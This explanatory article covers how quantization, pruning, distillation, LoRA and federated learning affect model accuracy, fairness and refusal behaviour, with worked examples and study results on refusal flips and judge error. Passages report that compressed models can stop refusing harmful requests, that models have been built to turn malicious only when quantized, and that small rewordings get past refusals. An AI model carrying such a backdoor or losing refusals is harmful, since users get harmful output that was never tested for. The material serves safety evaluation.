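# Safety and robustness of compressed, federated and transfer-learned models

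## Background: how models are made cheaper, and what is meant by robustness, fairness and safety

A trained machine-learning model consists mostly of numbers called weights, and a moderately sized language model has several billion of them. Engineers can make such a model cheaper to run or train in several ways. They can compress a finished model by storing its weights with fewer bits (quantization), removing some of them (pruning), replacing large tables of weights with smaller ones (low-rank factorization), or training a small model to imitate the large one (distillation). They can also adapt an existing model to a new task instead of starting from nothing (transfer learning), or spread the training over many devices that keep their own data (federated learning).

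The original model is the model before any such change, and a derived model is one that somebody makes from it and then deploys. Developers usually test the original for accuracy, resistance to attack, equal treatment of different groups of people and, if it is a chat model, refusal of harmful requests. But many people use only a derived model, and whether the test results still hold for that model depends largely on how the method used to make it changes the weights.

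### The costs, and where the cheaper models run

A large model's most visible requirement is memory. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) puts the weights of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at 326 GB when each weight takes 16 bits, more than any single graphics processor (GPU) of the time could hold. Much smaller models still take up a lot of memory on a home computer. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) measured Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion weights, at 14.96 GiB in 16-bit form and 69% less in a popular 4-bit format.

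Bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data from memory, limits how fast a language model produces text. The model produces one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the processor has to read the weights again for each token. The small computing board in *On-Device Qwen2.5* (2025) has a memory bandwidth of 19.2 GB per second. At that speed, a 16 GB model would need more than 0.8 seconds per token just to read its weights, and a model a quarter of the size would need about 0.2 seconds. Real gains tend to be smaller. On a server processor, Kurt got 2.83 tokens per second from the 16-bit Llama and 5.12 from the 4-bit version, which is less than twice as many, probably because unpacking the weights also takes time.

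In *Towards Green AI*, Basta (2026) ran five language models under ten quantization settings on four kinds of GPU and found that energy use closely tracks running time. Quantization cut energy use by up to a factor of four when the model wrote short answers. This is relative to 32-bit weights, so someone who already runs a model at 16 bits should expect a smaller saving.

Transfer learning and federated learning can help when data is scarce. A hospital with two thousand scans cannot train a good image model from scratch, but it can adapt one already trained on millions of ordinary photographs. Ten hospitals that are not allowed to pool their patients' records can still train a model together by sharing only model updates.

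Memory limits are tightest on phones. In June 2026 Apple announced AFM 3 Core Advanced, a phone model with 20 billion parameters (roughly, weights). According to ASCII.jp's *iPhoneの中で200億パラメーターAIが動く時代、来ちゃった* (2026), the phone keeps the whole model in flash storage and loads into working memory only the parts that a request needs, 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time. Apple leaves complex reasoning and tool use to a server model. Phones may soon run larger models. MacRumors' *Apple Exploring Ways to Run Much Larger AI Models Directly on iPhones* (2026) relays a report that a startup, PrismML, has run Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, with 27 billion parameters all active at once, on an iPhone 17 Pro. At 4 bits per weight that model would take 13.5 GB, so PrismML presumably uses well under 4 bits.

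Google's phone model, Gemini Nano 4, builds on Gemma 4, a family of models that anyone can download. Keverenge (2026), in *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?*, counted seven supported phones in August 2026, all Pixel 11 models or Samsung foldables. Published sizes for the two phone versions of Gemma 4 differ. The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 puts free agentic AI on your phone* gives about 1.3 GB and 2.5 GB after quantization, while Android Authority's *I tested Google's upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026) gives 4.2 GB and 5.9 GB without stating a precision. The two outlets may well be describing different files.

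The models for personal computers are larger. Shrivastava reports in *Google unveils Gemma 4 open models that can run on smartphones, PC* that Google designed the 26- and 31-billion-parameter versions to run on PCs, including machines with GPUs. A 12-billion-parameter version followed in June, and ケータイ Watch's *グーグル「Gemma 4 12B」発表、メモリー16GBで動作するAIモデル* (2026) reported that it runs on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. Twelve billion weights at 16 bits each take up 24 GB, so such a laptop can hold the model only in quantized form.

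Server operators also quantize models, more to run them on fewer chips than to make them fit. Frantar and colleagues used quantization to fit a 175-billion-parameter model on one GPU. Basta notes that NVIDIA's chips can multiply 8-bit and 4-bit numbers directly.

### Quantization

A quantizer replaces each weight by the nearest of a few evenly spaced values. Four bits can distinguish 16 codes. The symmetric scheme that Basta describes uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7, which leaves one code idle, together with a scale S, the distance between neighbouring values:

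S = (largest value − smallest value) / (7 − (−7))

code = round(w / S), and the model then computes with S · code in place of w.

Suppose the weights lie between −1 and 1. The step S is then 2/14, or 1/7. A weight of 0.30 is 2.1 steps from zero, so the quantizer rounds it to 2 steps, and the model then computes with 2/7, about 0.286. The error is about 0.014, and rounding cannot move any weight by more than half a step.

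Suppose one weight is now 7. The range has to stretch to −7 to 7, so the step grows to 1, and 0.30 becomes 0, as does every other weight smaller in size than 0.5. The outlier keeps its exact value, but most of its neighbours round to 0. This is why outliers matter so much in this field, for refusals as well as for accuracy.

The usual remedy is to give each small group of weights its own scale, so that an outlier affects only its own group. Basta gives typical group sizes of 32 to 128 weights. One 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, so "4-bit" storage really takes 4.5 bits. Kurt gives the standard approximation for the variance of the rounding error, S²/12, where S is the step size. Each additional bit roughly halves the step, which cuts the variance to about a quarter.

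People who download 4-bit language models will most often see the names GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF. GPTQ and AWQ are procedures for choosing the rounded values, while GGUF is a file format that includes a family of storage layouts.

GPTQ quantizes each layer's weights to keep the layer's output, rather than each weight, close to its original value. For a layer with weights W and sample inputs X, it looks for quantized weights Ŵ that make the squared difference between WX and ŴX small. It rounds the weights column by column, and after each rounding it adjusts the remaining weights to cancel as much of the error as possible. For example, suppose two weights are both 0.35, their inputs are always equal, and the quantization step is 1/7. Plain rounding sends both to 2/7, so their sum falls from 0.70 to 0.571. GPTQ rounds the first to 2/7, adds the missing 0.064 to the second to get 0.414, and rounds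 that to 3/7. The sum is then 0.714, much closer to the original. With real inputs, the size of each adjustment depends on how strongly the inputs vary together, which GPTQ estimates from a small calibration set of text. Frantar and colleagues quantized a model with 175 billion parameters in about four GPU hours.

*AWQ* (2023) observes that some weights matter more than others, and that protecting about 1% of them removes much of the damage from rounding. It identifies the important weights from the activations, the values that flow through the network, because a weight that multiplies large activations has a large effect. It then scales those weights up before rounding and scales their inputs down by the same factor, which keeps the product the same but reduces the rounding error. For example, if weights are rounded to the nearest seventh, a weight of 0.35 becomes 0.286. Doubling it to 0.70,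 rounding to 5/7 and halving the result gives 0.357, which is much closer. This works as long as the enlarged weight does not stretch the range of its group.

The GGUF formats come from llama.cpp, a community program for running language models on ordinary hardware, and *GSQ* (2026) describes them as widely used on local and edge devices. The older 4-bit layout, Q4_0, stores one scale for each block of 32 weights and also uses the code −8. Q4_1 adds an offset, which helps when the weights are not centred on zero. The newer "K-quants" divide super-blocks of 256 weights into smaller groups, whose scales are often quantized too. They also keep some sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. Because of this and the stored scales, Kurt's Q4_K_M file is 69% smaller than the 16-bit one, rather than the 75% expected from reducing every weight from 16 bits to four. The quantized model averaged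 69.15 over five benchmarks, against 69.47 for the original, and its perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, where lower is better) was 7.56 against 7.32.

These are all forms of post-training quantization, which works on a finished model without training it further. Quantization-aware training instead simulates the rounding during training so that the weights can adjust to it. This takes far more computing resources for large models, which Yang, He and colleagues (2024) give in *LLMCBench* as the reason post-training methods are more popular. Some systems also quantize the activations or the KV cache, which stores intermediate values of earlier tokens for a language model to reuse as it generates text.

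### Pruning, low-rank factorization and distillation

Pruning sets weights to zero or cuts out parts of the network, and sparsity is the share removed. The simplest version, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights closest to zero, regardless of the inputs they multiply. A weight of 0.5 on an input around 0.1 contributes about 0.05 to the output, while a weight of 0.2 on an input around 3 contributes about 0.6, yet magnitude pruning deletes the 0.2 first. Activation-aware pruning takes the inputs into account. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, Wanda, which ranks each weight by its size times the size of its input activation and so would delete the 0.5 first. SparseGPT, another common method, adjusts the surviving weights to compensate for the deleted ones, much as GPTQ compensates for quantization error.

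Setting weights to zero saves memory and computation only if the software or chip can skip the zeros, so their pattern matters. Unstructured pruning removes the lowest-scoring weights wherever they are, which does the least harm for a given sparsity but leaves irregular gaps. In the 2:4 pattern, two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, a regularity that some GPUs can exploit. Structured pruning removes whole channels, leaving a smaller network that runs fast on any hardware.

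Low-rank factorization replaces a large weight matrix W with the product of two thin, dense matrices, W ≈ UV. If W is 4,096 × 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers. If U is 4,096 × 512 and V is 512 × 4,096, together they hold 4.2 million, a quarter as many. However, UV has rank at most 512, so the factorization loses whatever W did in the directions it drops.

Distillation builds a new model altogether. A small student learns to reproduce the outputs of a large teacher, and these outputs carry more information than bare labels do. For a photograph of a husky the label is "dog", while the teacher may give 90% to dog, 9% to wolf and 1% to truck, which tells the student something about how the classes resemble each other. The usual loss combines both sources:

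L = (1 − α) · CE(y, p) + α · T² · KL(q_T ‖ p_T)

CE is the cross-entropy between the true label y and the student's prediction p, the ordinary training loss. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities p_T are from the teacher's q_T. The temperature T divides the models' raw scores before they are converted to probabilities. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities, so the small values for wolf and truck count for more. The factor T² keeps the two terms in balance as T changes. The developer chooses α, the weight on imitation. With language models, developers often skip the probabilities and train the student on text the teacher has written. Either method gives the student information about the teacher's behaviour only on the chosen inputs.

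### Transfer learning and LoRA

Transfer learning reuses what a network learned on one task for another. A network trained to classify photographs, for example, has learned to detect edges, textures and shapes, which are also useful for X-rays. The version that takes the least computation freezes the existing network and trains only a new final layer for the new task. Full fine-tuning continues training every weight on the new, usually much smaller dataset. It is more flexible but needs far more memory, because the computer has to store a gradient for each weight and, with the common optimizers, two running averages as well.

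LoRA (low-rank adaptation) sits between them. It freezes the original weight matrix W and learns an addition to it, so that the layer computes with

W + BA

where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. For the matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 above and a rank of 8, B and A hold 65,536 numbers between them, about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in W. Training starts with B at zero, so the derived model begins as an exact copy of the original and drifts from there. Afterwards the developer can add BA into W once and for all, or keep it as a small separate file and swap it in when the task calls for it. The original weights survive intact in that second arrangement, but the model's behaviour comes from the sum.

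### One round of federated averaging

In federated learning the clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks, hold the data, and a server coordinates them. The standard procedure is federated averaging. At the start of a round the server picks some clients and sends them the current model. Each client trains it for a while on its own data and sends back the changed weights, and the server then forms the new model as a weighted average:

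w_new = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

Here w_k are the weights that client k returns, n_k is the number of training examples it has, and n is the total number of examples across all clients in the round. The next round starts from w_new.

Suppose two clients take part, one with 900 examples and one with 100, and a single weight starts the round at 0.50. The large client returns 0.60 and the small one 0.20. The new value is 0.9 · 0.60 + 0.1 · 0.20 = 0.56, so the shared weight rises even though the small client's data pulled it down. The formula gives every example equal influence, so clients with more examples have more influence on the result. The server also averages the returned models without checking them against the clients' data, which it never sees.

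### Robustness, fairness and refusal

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For images, "slightly" can be defined exactly. The attacker adds a disturbance δ to an image x, changing no pixel by more than a limit ε, often 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and searches for a δ that turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The attack has to be stated because a weak search for δ will make any model look robust. Text has no such exact limit, and attackers swap synonyms or introduce typing errors. Yang and colleagues define robustness in language models more broadly, as the ability to properly handle both hostile text and input unlike the training data.

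Fairness has many definitions, and the ones relevant here compare groups. For example, suppose a model approves loans for two groups of 100 applicants each. In group A, 60 people would repay, and in group B, 40 would. The model approves 54 of the 60 and 30 of the 40, and nobody else. Its accuracy is 94% for group A and 90% for group B, a gap of 4 points. Demographic parity compares approval rates, which are 54% and 30%, a gap of 24 points. Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among those who would repay, which are 90% and 75%, a gap of 15 points. A model that approved exactly the people who would repay would have no gap in equal opportunity but a 20-point gap in demographic parity. A claim that a derived model is as fair as the original therefore needs to specify the measure.

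For language models, safety here mainly means the behaviour that developers instil after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. After pre-training alone, a model will often continue a request for bomb-making instructions as readily as a request for a recipe. In safety training, developers fine-tune the model on examples of declined requests, or reward it for answers that human or automatic raters prefer. This changes the same weights that are later rounded in quantization and adjusted when users fine-tune the model.

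A refusal is a response that declines a harmful request, and the refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. This rate is best read alongside the rate for harmless requests, because a model that declines everything has a perfect refusal rate but is useless. Hong and colleagues use the word differently, counting as a refusal any response outside the expected set of answers, such as one that is neither "agree" nor "disagree", even when the model has merely misunderstood the question.

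## What it means for a derived model to keep a property

A claim that a 4-bit model is as safe as the original usually rests on one comparison, in which the two models got about the same score on some test. But people who say that compression "preserves" a property can mean any of four things:

- the two models have the same average score over a whole test set;
- they have the same score for every group of people or kind of input;
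- they give the same answer to each input;
- an attacker who searches for inputs that break the model does no better against the derived model than against the original.

If a derived model gives the same answers as the original on a fixed test set, it also has the same score for each group, and therefore the same average. The reverse does not hold. The loan model described earlier has an accuracy of 94% for group A and 90% for group B. A derived model with accuracies of 98% and 86% has the same average, 92%, but the gap between the groups has grown from 4 points to 12.

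Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, ran ten chat models and 50 quantized versions of them through 13 tests of social bias, and found that bias can change much more in individual models than it does on average. One test asks questions that are too vague to answer, so the unbiased reply is that nobody can tell. Averaged over all models, quantization changed the share of biased responses by −1.1% for questions about short people and +1.6% for questions about men. For the quantized versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, the changes were −10.3% and +7%. The most extreme results, −14.1% and +18.6%, come from two different models, although Hua and colleagues present them in their conclusion as a range within one model.

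Group scores can also stay the same while individual answers change, if the changes within each group cancel out. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted the answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right after compression, which they called flips. Under six quantization schemes, accuracy on seven benchmarks changed by at most 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

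It is surprising that flips cancel, because a four-option question has three wrong answers and one right one, so random disturbance should do more harm than good. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 had an average margin of 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. A 4-bit version changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. More than a third of the changed wrong answers became right, presumably because the right option was often the model's second choice.

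Two models can give identical answers on a test set and still differ in the worst case. Suppose a model refuses a request when some internal score is above zero, and an attacker can lower that score by at most 0.5 by rewording the request. The original model gives a request a score of 0.9 and the derived model gives it 0.3, so both refuse. If the attacker lowers both scores by 0.5, they become 0.4 and −0.2, and only the derived model answers. Testing both models on a thousand requests like this one, without rewording, would show no difference in their answers. Two models that agreed on every possible input would have the same worst case, but no test set can cover them all.

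### Same answers, different reasons

Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025) set an even stricter standard in *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*. They call two models trust-equivalent only if they rely on the same parts of the input and their confidence is equally reliable. They fine-tuned the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 for two tasks, including judging whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, the largest model was right 91.1% of the time and the smallest 85.5%.

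For each input, they used LIME and SHAP, two standard estimation methods, to find the three words that most influenced each model. They measured the overlap between two models' lists by dividing the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both lists, so lists sharing one word score 0.2 and lists sharing two score 0.5. The overlap between the largest and smallest models averaged 0.193 with LIME and 0.344 with SHAP. When prompted for its confidence, the smallest model output 99% on average, far above its accuracy, while the largest output about 90%, close to its accuracy.

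This is limited evidence about compression because Meta trained the three Llama-2 sizes separately, so none of them derives from another. The study does include one clearly derived model, DistilBERT, which was distilled from the language model BERT-base. On the same sentence task, its word lists overlapped with BERT-base's by 0.45 (LIME) and 0.36 (SHAP). Rai and colleagues do not report how much two copies of the same model would agree after fine-tuning with different random seeds, so chance in training may account for part of the disagreement. They do show that a shared family name and similar accuracy are poor grounds for assuming similar behaviour.

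### Refusal flips

For safety, the flips that matter most go in one direction. A refusal flip is a harmful request that the original model refuses and the derived model answers. The flip rate is

flip rate = (requests the original refuses and the derived model answers) / (requests the original refuses)

Suppose that developers send the same 1,000 harmful requests to both models, with these results:

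| | Derived model refuses | Derived model answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Original answers | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Both models have a refusal rate of 90%. But 50 of the original's 900 refusals have become answers, a flip rate of 5.6%.

The derived model may be more dangerous than the original even though each answers 100 harmful requests, because some requests may be more dangerous than others. The developers may have read the original's 100 answers and found them mild, or built a filter to catch them, but nobody has looked at the derived model's 50 new answers.

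Real models come close to the example. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, quantized the KV cache of eleven models without changing their weights. With a 4-bit cache, Mixtral-8x7B refused 72.7% of 520 harmful requests, the same rate as before, but it stopped refusing 10.6% of the requests it had originally refused. That is about 40 requests, so it must have started refusing about 40 others. Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%, although it stopped refusing 15.2% of the requests it had originally refused.

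The same model can also make different decisions on the same prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports on Llama 3.1 8B, run 20 times on each of 876 harmful prompts with different random seeds and temperatures (the setting for how much chance enters the choice of words). On 32% of the prompts, at least one run led to a different decision. Twenty runs give far more opportunity for a change than a single comparison does, so this figure is not directly comparable with a flip rate of 5.6%. Fixing the temperature at zero removes most of the randomness, but not all of it. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026), merely processing requests together in batches flipped 0.51% of safety results and 0.14% of results on knowledge and reasoning. A fair test therefore also compares the original model with itself. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) summarizes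 a method by Blagojevich and Sunderland that counts only the flips beyond those that restarts, batching and a change of software produce.

### The argument that the original's tests are enough

Anyone who publishes a compressed model alongside the original's safety results relies on an argument of roughly this form:

1. The derived model differs little from the original.
2. A small average difference means a small difference in safety behaviour.
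3. What holds on ordinary inputs also holds under attack.
4. Nobody exploits the difference.

If all four are true, the original's safety tests cover the derived model.

Dutta and colleagues separate measures of capability, such as accuracy and perplexity, from measures of distance, such as flips and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities. Only measures of distance bear on the premise that the derived model differs little from the original, because a derived model can match the original's accuracy while answering different questions correctly. A flip rate well above the rate at which the original disagrees with itself would count against the premise. By that test, the premise often fails at 4 bits and sometimes holds at 8 bits, where one scheme Dutta and colleagues tested produced almost no flips.

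A small average difference does not guarantee unchanged safety behaviour, because changes on individual tokens can cancel out in the average. Perplexity depends on the mean of the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to the actual next tokens. If compression changes two of these logarithms from −1 and −3 to −2 and −2, the mean and the perplexity stay the same, although the model has become less sure of one token and surer of the other. Mistral-7B's perplexity rose by only 3% in the test that flipped 15.2% of its refusals. Conversely, with a 3-bit cache, Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity rose from 6.4 to 31, but only 1.7% of its refusals flipped.

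There is also a theoretical reason to expect uneven damage. In *QuantiBias*'s (2026) model, quantization shifts each decision by a random amount of typical size σ, which doubles with every bit removed. A decision with margin m then flips with probability Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A decision with a margin of 4σ almost never flips, while one with a margin of σ/2 flips 31% of the time. Removing one more bit raises these probabilities to 2.3% and 40%. *QuantiBias* attributes wide margins to refusals of openly harmful requests, because safety training reinforces them directly, and reports that these refusals survived quantization while bias in open-ended answers worsened. This need not conflict with Xu and colleagues' results. Mistral-7B refused only 63% of the requests to begin with, so many of its refusals probably had narrow margins.

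A derived model that matches the original on ordinary requests but fails more often under attack would be evidence against assuming that models that behave alike on ordinary inputs also behave alike under attack. Even for a single model, the refusal rate on fixed prompts is a poor guide to behavior under attack. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) reports overall refusal rates above 94% for two GPT-4-series models, but about a third of the prompts they refused got at least one answer after small rewordings that kept the meaning. A proper test of the assumption has to attack both models and let the attacker adapt to each, because an attack tuned to the original may miss the derived model's own weak points.

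No benchmark can establish the assumption that nobody exploits the difference, because it depends on what people do. If an attacker can find the flipped requests and send only those, a flip rate of 5.6% offers no protection. An attacker can also tamper with the model before it is compressed. Xu and colleagues cite 2024 work by Egashira and colleagues, who built models that turn malicious when quantized. A user who tests such a model only at full precision, then compresses it, will miss the malicious behavior.

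### The case for relying on the original's tests

Still, there is good support for the argument. Developers try to change models as little as possible when they compress them, and with light compression they often succeed. With an 8-bit cache, eight of Xu and colleagues' eleven models flipped fewer than 1% of their refusals on the set of 520 requests, and the worst flipped 3.2%. Hua and colleagues found that 8-bit weights significantly changed about 2% of their bias scores, against 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods. Differences this small can be hard to tell from the original model's own variation, and retesting wastes money if it can't detect them.

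Full retesting is also expensive. Hua and colleagues evaluated 5.1 million responses to test ten original models and 50 quantized versions for bias alone. A popular open model might have twenty fine-tuned versions, each in ten quantized formats, which makes 200 derived models. If specialists spent 100 hours trying to break each one, the work would take 20,000 hours. Few of the volunteers who publish such models could pay for that, and a rule requiring it might push people towards untested copies.

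This is a strong case against repeating every test on every derived model, but a weak one against testing at all. Xu and colleagues could generate an original model's responses in as little as an hour and a half, and comparing two models on the same prompts takes little more than a second run. They also found that 8-bit formats can differ widely in their effect on refusals. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 0.2% of its refusals with an evenly spaced 8-bit cache, but 30.3% with an 8-bit floating-point format in a widely used server program. A quick paired test would have caught the larger loss. The original model's results are a reasonable starting point for light compression where attacks are unlikely, but they become less reliable as precision falls or users become less trustworthy.

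### Sampling error and judge error

One problem with paired tests is sample size. If a model refuses 90% of requests and a developer tries 100, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. For the difference between two models tested on separate samples, the standard error is √2 times as large, about 4.2 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 8 points either way. A fall from 90% to 84% could easily be chance.

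Testing both models on the same prompts reduces the error, because only prompts on which they differ add to it. If one prompt in 100 changes from refusal to answer and another changes from answer to refusal, the margin of error shrinks to just under 3 points. The flip rate is still uncertain. Five flips among 90 refusals is again 5.6%, but the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 12%. Finding no flips among 90 refusals doesn't prove safety either, since a model with a true flip rate of 3% would produce that result about 6% of the time.

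Safety scores for fine-tuned models also vary between training runs, and testing on more prompts cannot remove this variation. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model five times on the same harmless data, changing only the random seed. After four passes through the data, the model fulfilled 73% of 440 unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another, so a study with only one training run could have reported either figure.

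Researchers usually have another model, the judge, label the responses, and judges make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automatic judges with human labels. On a set of 400 responses, the best judge agreed with the humans 92.3% of the time and labelled 5.8% of failed attacks as successes. On a harder set without plain refusals, one widely used judge was 85.5% accurate, but about a third of the attacks it labelled as successes had failed. The choice of judge can also change a study's main result. In *The Instability of Safety*, 32% of prompts had inconsistent decisions under one judge and 27.3% under another.

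Judge errors especially distort flip rates. Suppose an original model and its derived model behave identically, refusing the same 900 of 1,000 requests, and a judge mislabels 6% of responses at random. The judge will label about 852 of the original's responses as refusals, and will label the derived model's response as an answer in about 56 of those cases. The measured flip rate is then 6.6%, although the true rate is zero. Real errors are less random, since a consistent judge gives identical texts the same label. When Xu and colleagues had people relabel 200 responses, the flip rates they checked changed by less than one percentage point, though 200 responses from four models is a small sample.

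Evaluations can also misclassify incoherent text as either compliance or refusal. Some early studies counted an attack as successful whenever the response did not open with a stock refusal phrase, so they counted gibberish as compliance. Under that rule, a heavily quantized small model that can no longer write a sentence appears to have become dangerous. More capable judges can make a similar mistake. In Fraser and colleagues' study, a model asked for insults to use on a relative replied with a harmless remark about the economy, and the judge marked the request as fulfilled. Xu and colleagues instead told their human raters to label garbled text as a refusal, which avoids false alarms but can make a broken model appear safe. Labelling incoherent responses separately avoids both errors.

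## Which inputs and which groups lose accuracy when a model is compressed

Image classifiers are convenient for studying whether compression reduces accuracy unevenly, because each answer can be checked against the test image's label without a judge. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) studied this on a large scale in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* Their largest dataset was ImageNet, which contains photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. Models trained in exactly the same way still differ by chance, so the researchers trained 30 models for each setting and compared the sets. They pruned the smallest weights gradually during training, which let the remaining weights adjust, and they quantized finished models from 32 bits to 16 or 8.

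For each class, Hooker and colleagues subtracted the model's overall accuracy from its accuracy on that class. Suppose the unpruned models recognise 80% of crabs and 77% of all images, a difference of +3 points. If the pruned models recognise 70% of crabs and 73% of all images, the difference is −3, so crabs have lost 6 points relative to the average. The researchers then used Welch's t-test, which tests whether two sets of numbers have different means, to compare the 30 differences from the pruned models with the 30 from the unpruned ones. They counted a class as disproportionately affected if a shift that large would occur by chance at most 5% of the time.

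They also looked for single images on which the two sets of models disagree. If the most common answer among the 30 compressed models differs from the most common answer among the 30 originals, they call the image a Pruning Identified Exemplar, or, more simply, a disputed image. The true label plays no part in this definition. On ImageNet they found:

| Compression | Accuracy | Classes that shifted significantly | Disputed images |
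|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% sparsity | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% sparsity | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% sparsity | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% sparsity | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit, fixed point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

At 90% sparsity, overall accuracy fell by only 4 points, but accuracy on 637 of the 1,000 classes shifted relative to the average. Some classes gained, but the average loss was much larger than the average gain.

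A 5% threshold applied to 1,000 classes flags about 50 by chance, so the smallest counts in the table, 58 classes for 16-bit weights and 68 for 30% sparsity, are close to what chance alone would produce. Storing weights in 16 bits barely changes a model, so most of its 2,019 disputed images probably reflect random variation in training. Quantization appears to shift fewer classes than pruning for a similar saving in storage. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts storage by 75%, and the nearest pruning level, 70% sparsity, shifted three times as many classes as fixed-point quantization did.

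### What the disputed images have in common

Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe 1,230 ImageNet images without telling them which were disputed. The volunteers judged that 44% of the disputed images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. They found several objects in 59% of the disputed images, compared with 40% of the others, and a wrong or inadequate label on 20%, compared with 9%. Blur and similar flaws were about equally common in both groups.

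These are mostly hard images, but a changed answer on some of them does no harm. If a photograph shows a paddle and a canoe, and pruning changes the answer from one to the other, the model's score drops even though both objects are in the picture. Rare images and mislabelled ones are also easy to confuse, because a model gives the listed label a low probability in both cases. D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021), in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, separated them by showing a model extra flipped and cropped copies of the images it was least sure of. Its confidence rose on the rare images and mostly stayed low on the mislabelled ones. They did not test compressed models, but their method could help show how much of the accuracy lost to pruning is on correctly labelled images.

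Pruning also reduces accuracy more on degraded images than on clean ones. At 90% sparsity, the relative drop in accuracy was about 5% on clean images, 8% on images with altered brightness (from 69.5% to 64.1%), and 40% on images with impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white (from 42.2% to 25.3%). A test on clean photographs would therefore badly underestimate the loss of accuracy on images from a cheap camera at night.

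### Who the affected images show

CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits labelled for 40 features, such as smiling. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained models to recognise blond hair in these portraits. People with features that are rare in the training data were overrepresented among the disputed images. Blond women make up 14% of the training images and blond men only 0.85%.

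At 95% sparsity, the overall accuracy of models that detect blond hair fell from 94.73% to 93.39%. The rate at which they wrongly labelled men blond rose by 50%, compared with 6% for women, and for older men it doubled. Hooker and colleagues emphasise these relative increases, but the underlying rates are small, and the rate for men rose only from 0.93% to about 1.4%. The rate at which the models missed blond hair rose from 19% to about 27% for women and from 63% to about 68% for men. The combined error rate rose by about a quarter for each sex.

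The evidence that pruning widened the gap between groups is stronger for age than for men and women, where the result depends on the measure. The total error rate rose by 36% for older people and 21% for younger ones, from similar starting points. Even the unpruned models missed nearly two thirds of blond men, a rare group.

### Why rare and hard examples lose more

Hooker and colleagues suggest that a large network uses most of its capacity to represent unusual examples. If so, pruning can remove many weights with little effect on common examples. Magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero, might remove the very weights that unusual examples depend on. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and 90% of training examples have a loss of w²/2, which is lowest at w = 0, while the other 10% have a loss of (w − 1)²/2, which is lowest at w = 1. Training minimizes the average loss,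 which puts w at 0.1. Magnitude pruning might then set this small weight to 0, which would increase the loss on the 10%.

This weight matters a lot to a few examples, but it is small because those examples are few. Magnitude pruning therefore removes it early. The average loss rises only from 0.045 to 0.050, but the loss on the small group rises from 0.405 to 0.500. The loss on the large group falls from 0.005 to zero.

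Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, generalise this idea. They define the excessive loss of a group a as the increase in its average loss J after pruning:

R(a) = J(θ̄; D_a) − J(θ*; D_a)

Here θ* stands for the original weights, θ̄ for the pruned weights and D_a for the group's data. They then approximate the loss around θ* by its slope and curvature, which gives an upper bound:

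R(a) ≤ ‖g_a‖ · ‖θ̄ − θ*‖ + ½ · λ(H_a) · ‖θ̄ − θ*‖² + third-order terms

The gradient g_a measures how steeply the group's loss changes as the weights move, and λ(H_a) is the curvature of that loss in its most sharply curved direction. Pruning moves the weights by the distance ‖θ̄ − θ*‖, which is the same for every group, so the groups' bounds can differ only because of the gradient and the curvature.

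In the one-weight model, the distance is 0.1 and the curvature is 1 for both groups. The small group's gradient has size 0.9, so its bound is 0.09 + 0.005 = 0.095, exactly the increase in its loss from 0.405 to 0.500. The large group's gradient has size 0.1, so its bound is 0.015, although its loss fell. The bound uses only the size of the gradient, so it is the same whether pruning moves the weights in a harmful or a helpful direction.

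Training brings the gradient of the average loss to about zero, but not the gradient for each group. With two groups of n_a and n_b examples, the condition is

n_a · g_a + n_b · g_b = 0

so a group nine times as large has a gradient one ninth the size. With three or more groups this equation no longer fixes the order, but in the face data that Tran and colleagues used, smaller groups did tend to have larger gradients.

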